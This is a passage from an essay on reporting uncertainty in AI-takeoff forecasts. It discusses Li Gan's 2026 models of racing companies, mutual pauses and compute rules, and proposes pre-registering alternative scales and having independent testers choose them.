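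That economist is Li Gan of Texas A&M University, who wrote several papers in autumn 2026 on how companies and governments could slow AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. Takeoff in the model runs from an Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months in the baseline, where the companies race. A common rule on how much computing power they may use for research would lengthen it to 69 months.

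Gan took the 18 months from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. He calls it a scenario input, not an estimate. His table of inputs marks which numbers are targets from that example, which are his assumptions, and which he fitted, so the table would meet much of the first requirement.

The project's own forecasts of this period are much less certain than a single figure suggests. According to Gan, their medians run from 9 to 18 months and their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. He tests takeoffs of 9 to 36 months and calls the longest "a slow case". Because 36 months is shorter than even the lowest 90th percentile, every forecast gives more than a 10% chance of a longer takeoff.

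Short takeoffs cause problems too. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and he adjusts the value of a head start until that choice is the best one for each company. No value works if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, so he can't calibrate the model to the 9-month median at the low end of the source's range. When he keeps the value of a head start fixed instead, companies in the 9-month case put 95% of their computing power into research, the maximum allowed, and finish in 7 months.

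His main qualitative result still holds. With the value of a head start fixed, removing the competition for the lead closes 91% to 92% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule at every length he tests. That share depends on another arbitrary choice, the order in which he removes the two causes of racing. He handles this well by reporting that competition accounts for 91% of the baseline gap if removed first and 39% if removed second, along with the average of 65%. Forecasters could likewise report the result for each scale beside any average.

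*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, studies a pause agreed by two rival countries. The length of takeoff matters for some of its results but not others.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Last month in which both countries still gain from the agreement | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe with a 24-month mutual pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a 36-month mutual pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |
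| Chance of catastrophe if only the leading country pauses, at its best time | 29% | 49% |

An official could almost ignore the length of takeoff when estimating how long an agreement can last, but not when estimating how much risk a pause removes, because the remaining risk is about four times as high in the slower case. The Gan paper reports both results in its appendix, but its abstract gives only the 18.9 months. A third paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), concludes that the length of takeoff "matters little" for whether customers or research should give up computing power for safety work.

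Testing the 90th percentiles would take more than entering a larger number in the same model. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout takeoff. That gives a 64-fold increase over 36 months, but 31 doublings, or a factor of about two billion, over 15.5 years. A takeoff that long probably means that growth in computing power has slowed, so an economist who wants to study it needs to know which inputs produced the slow runs. Samples would include that information, but the published percentiles don't.

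### Would this cost too much, or tell readers too much?

Testing the scales takes little computing. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, according to METR's note. Two scales for each would give about 8.6 billion combinations, but changing one scale at a time takes only 33 reweightings of saved runs. Finding the fair scales for 33 inputs takes a person longer, though the forecaster can save much of that time by starting with the widest ranges. If the top of a range is less than 1.5 times the bottom, switching between a flat prior on the quantity and a flat prior on its inverse changes the input's median by about 4% at most. Inputs that appear in an exponent need a rerun even if their range is narrow, because small changes in them can have large effects. METR built its eight-input model partly because complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand, and a smaller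 model also takes less time to check.

A long report may also make the answer hard to find. Kruschke's example report is extensive even though it compares only the star ratings of two films. To avoid this, the guidelines recommend putting each item in either the main text or an appendix, depending on the audience. For a forecast, the main text needs the central result, the spread across scales and a table like the one in the toy report. A forecaster with 33 inputs would list only those for which the choice of scale changes the result by more than the stated amount.

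Readers will often quote one sentence, so the spread should be in the same sentence as the central figure. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates. Planners who follow this advice need an early case and a late case more than a precise median, and rerunning the model on several scales provides both. Some readers may wrongly conclude from a range of 17% to 69% that forecasters know nothing, but publishing only 29% to avoid this would mislead them about how much the evidence shows.

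### Who chooses the alternatives?

A standard reporting list will not stop a forecaster or a critic from picking the alternatives that suit them. Kruschke assumes researchers report all their relevant analyses and acknowledges his guidelines are not designed to prevent selective reporting.

One safeguard is to choose the alternatives before running the model. Lifland and colleagues took a step in this direction in August 2026. They wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that they tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting his. Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods for dating an Automated Coder agreed, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the dates. His argument depends on that order, which readers have to take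 on trust.

A dated public list would be easier to verify. The AI Futures Project intends to update its forecasts regularly, so each update could end by listing the scales, ranges and growth curves that the next one will test. The list should include every alternative, because registering only one would not show how much the forecast changes under the others.

One drawback of fixing the list is that good alternatives sometimes appear late. The project began to use uplift minus 1 only after publishing a model based on time horizons, and a strict rule would have delayed the use of the better measure. Forecasters could add new scales at any time if they label them as late additions and still report the results for the original list.

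Advance registration is also less useful for a model that its developers have run many times. They already know that superexponential growth brings the date forward and roughly by how much, so they can predict which alternatives will give inconvenient results. Someone else should therefore choose some of the alternatives. The independent testers that Sarma and colleagues call for could do this, since they would not belong to the companies whose future they predict. It would help even if a forecaster just asked a known critic to name one scale for each influential input before the next run, and published the results whatever they were.
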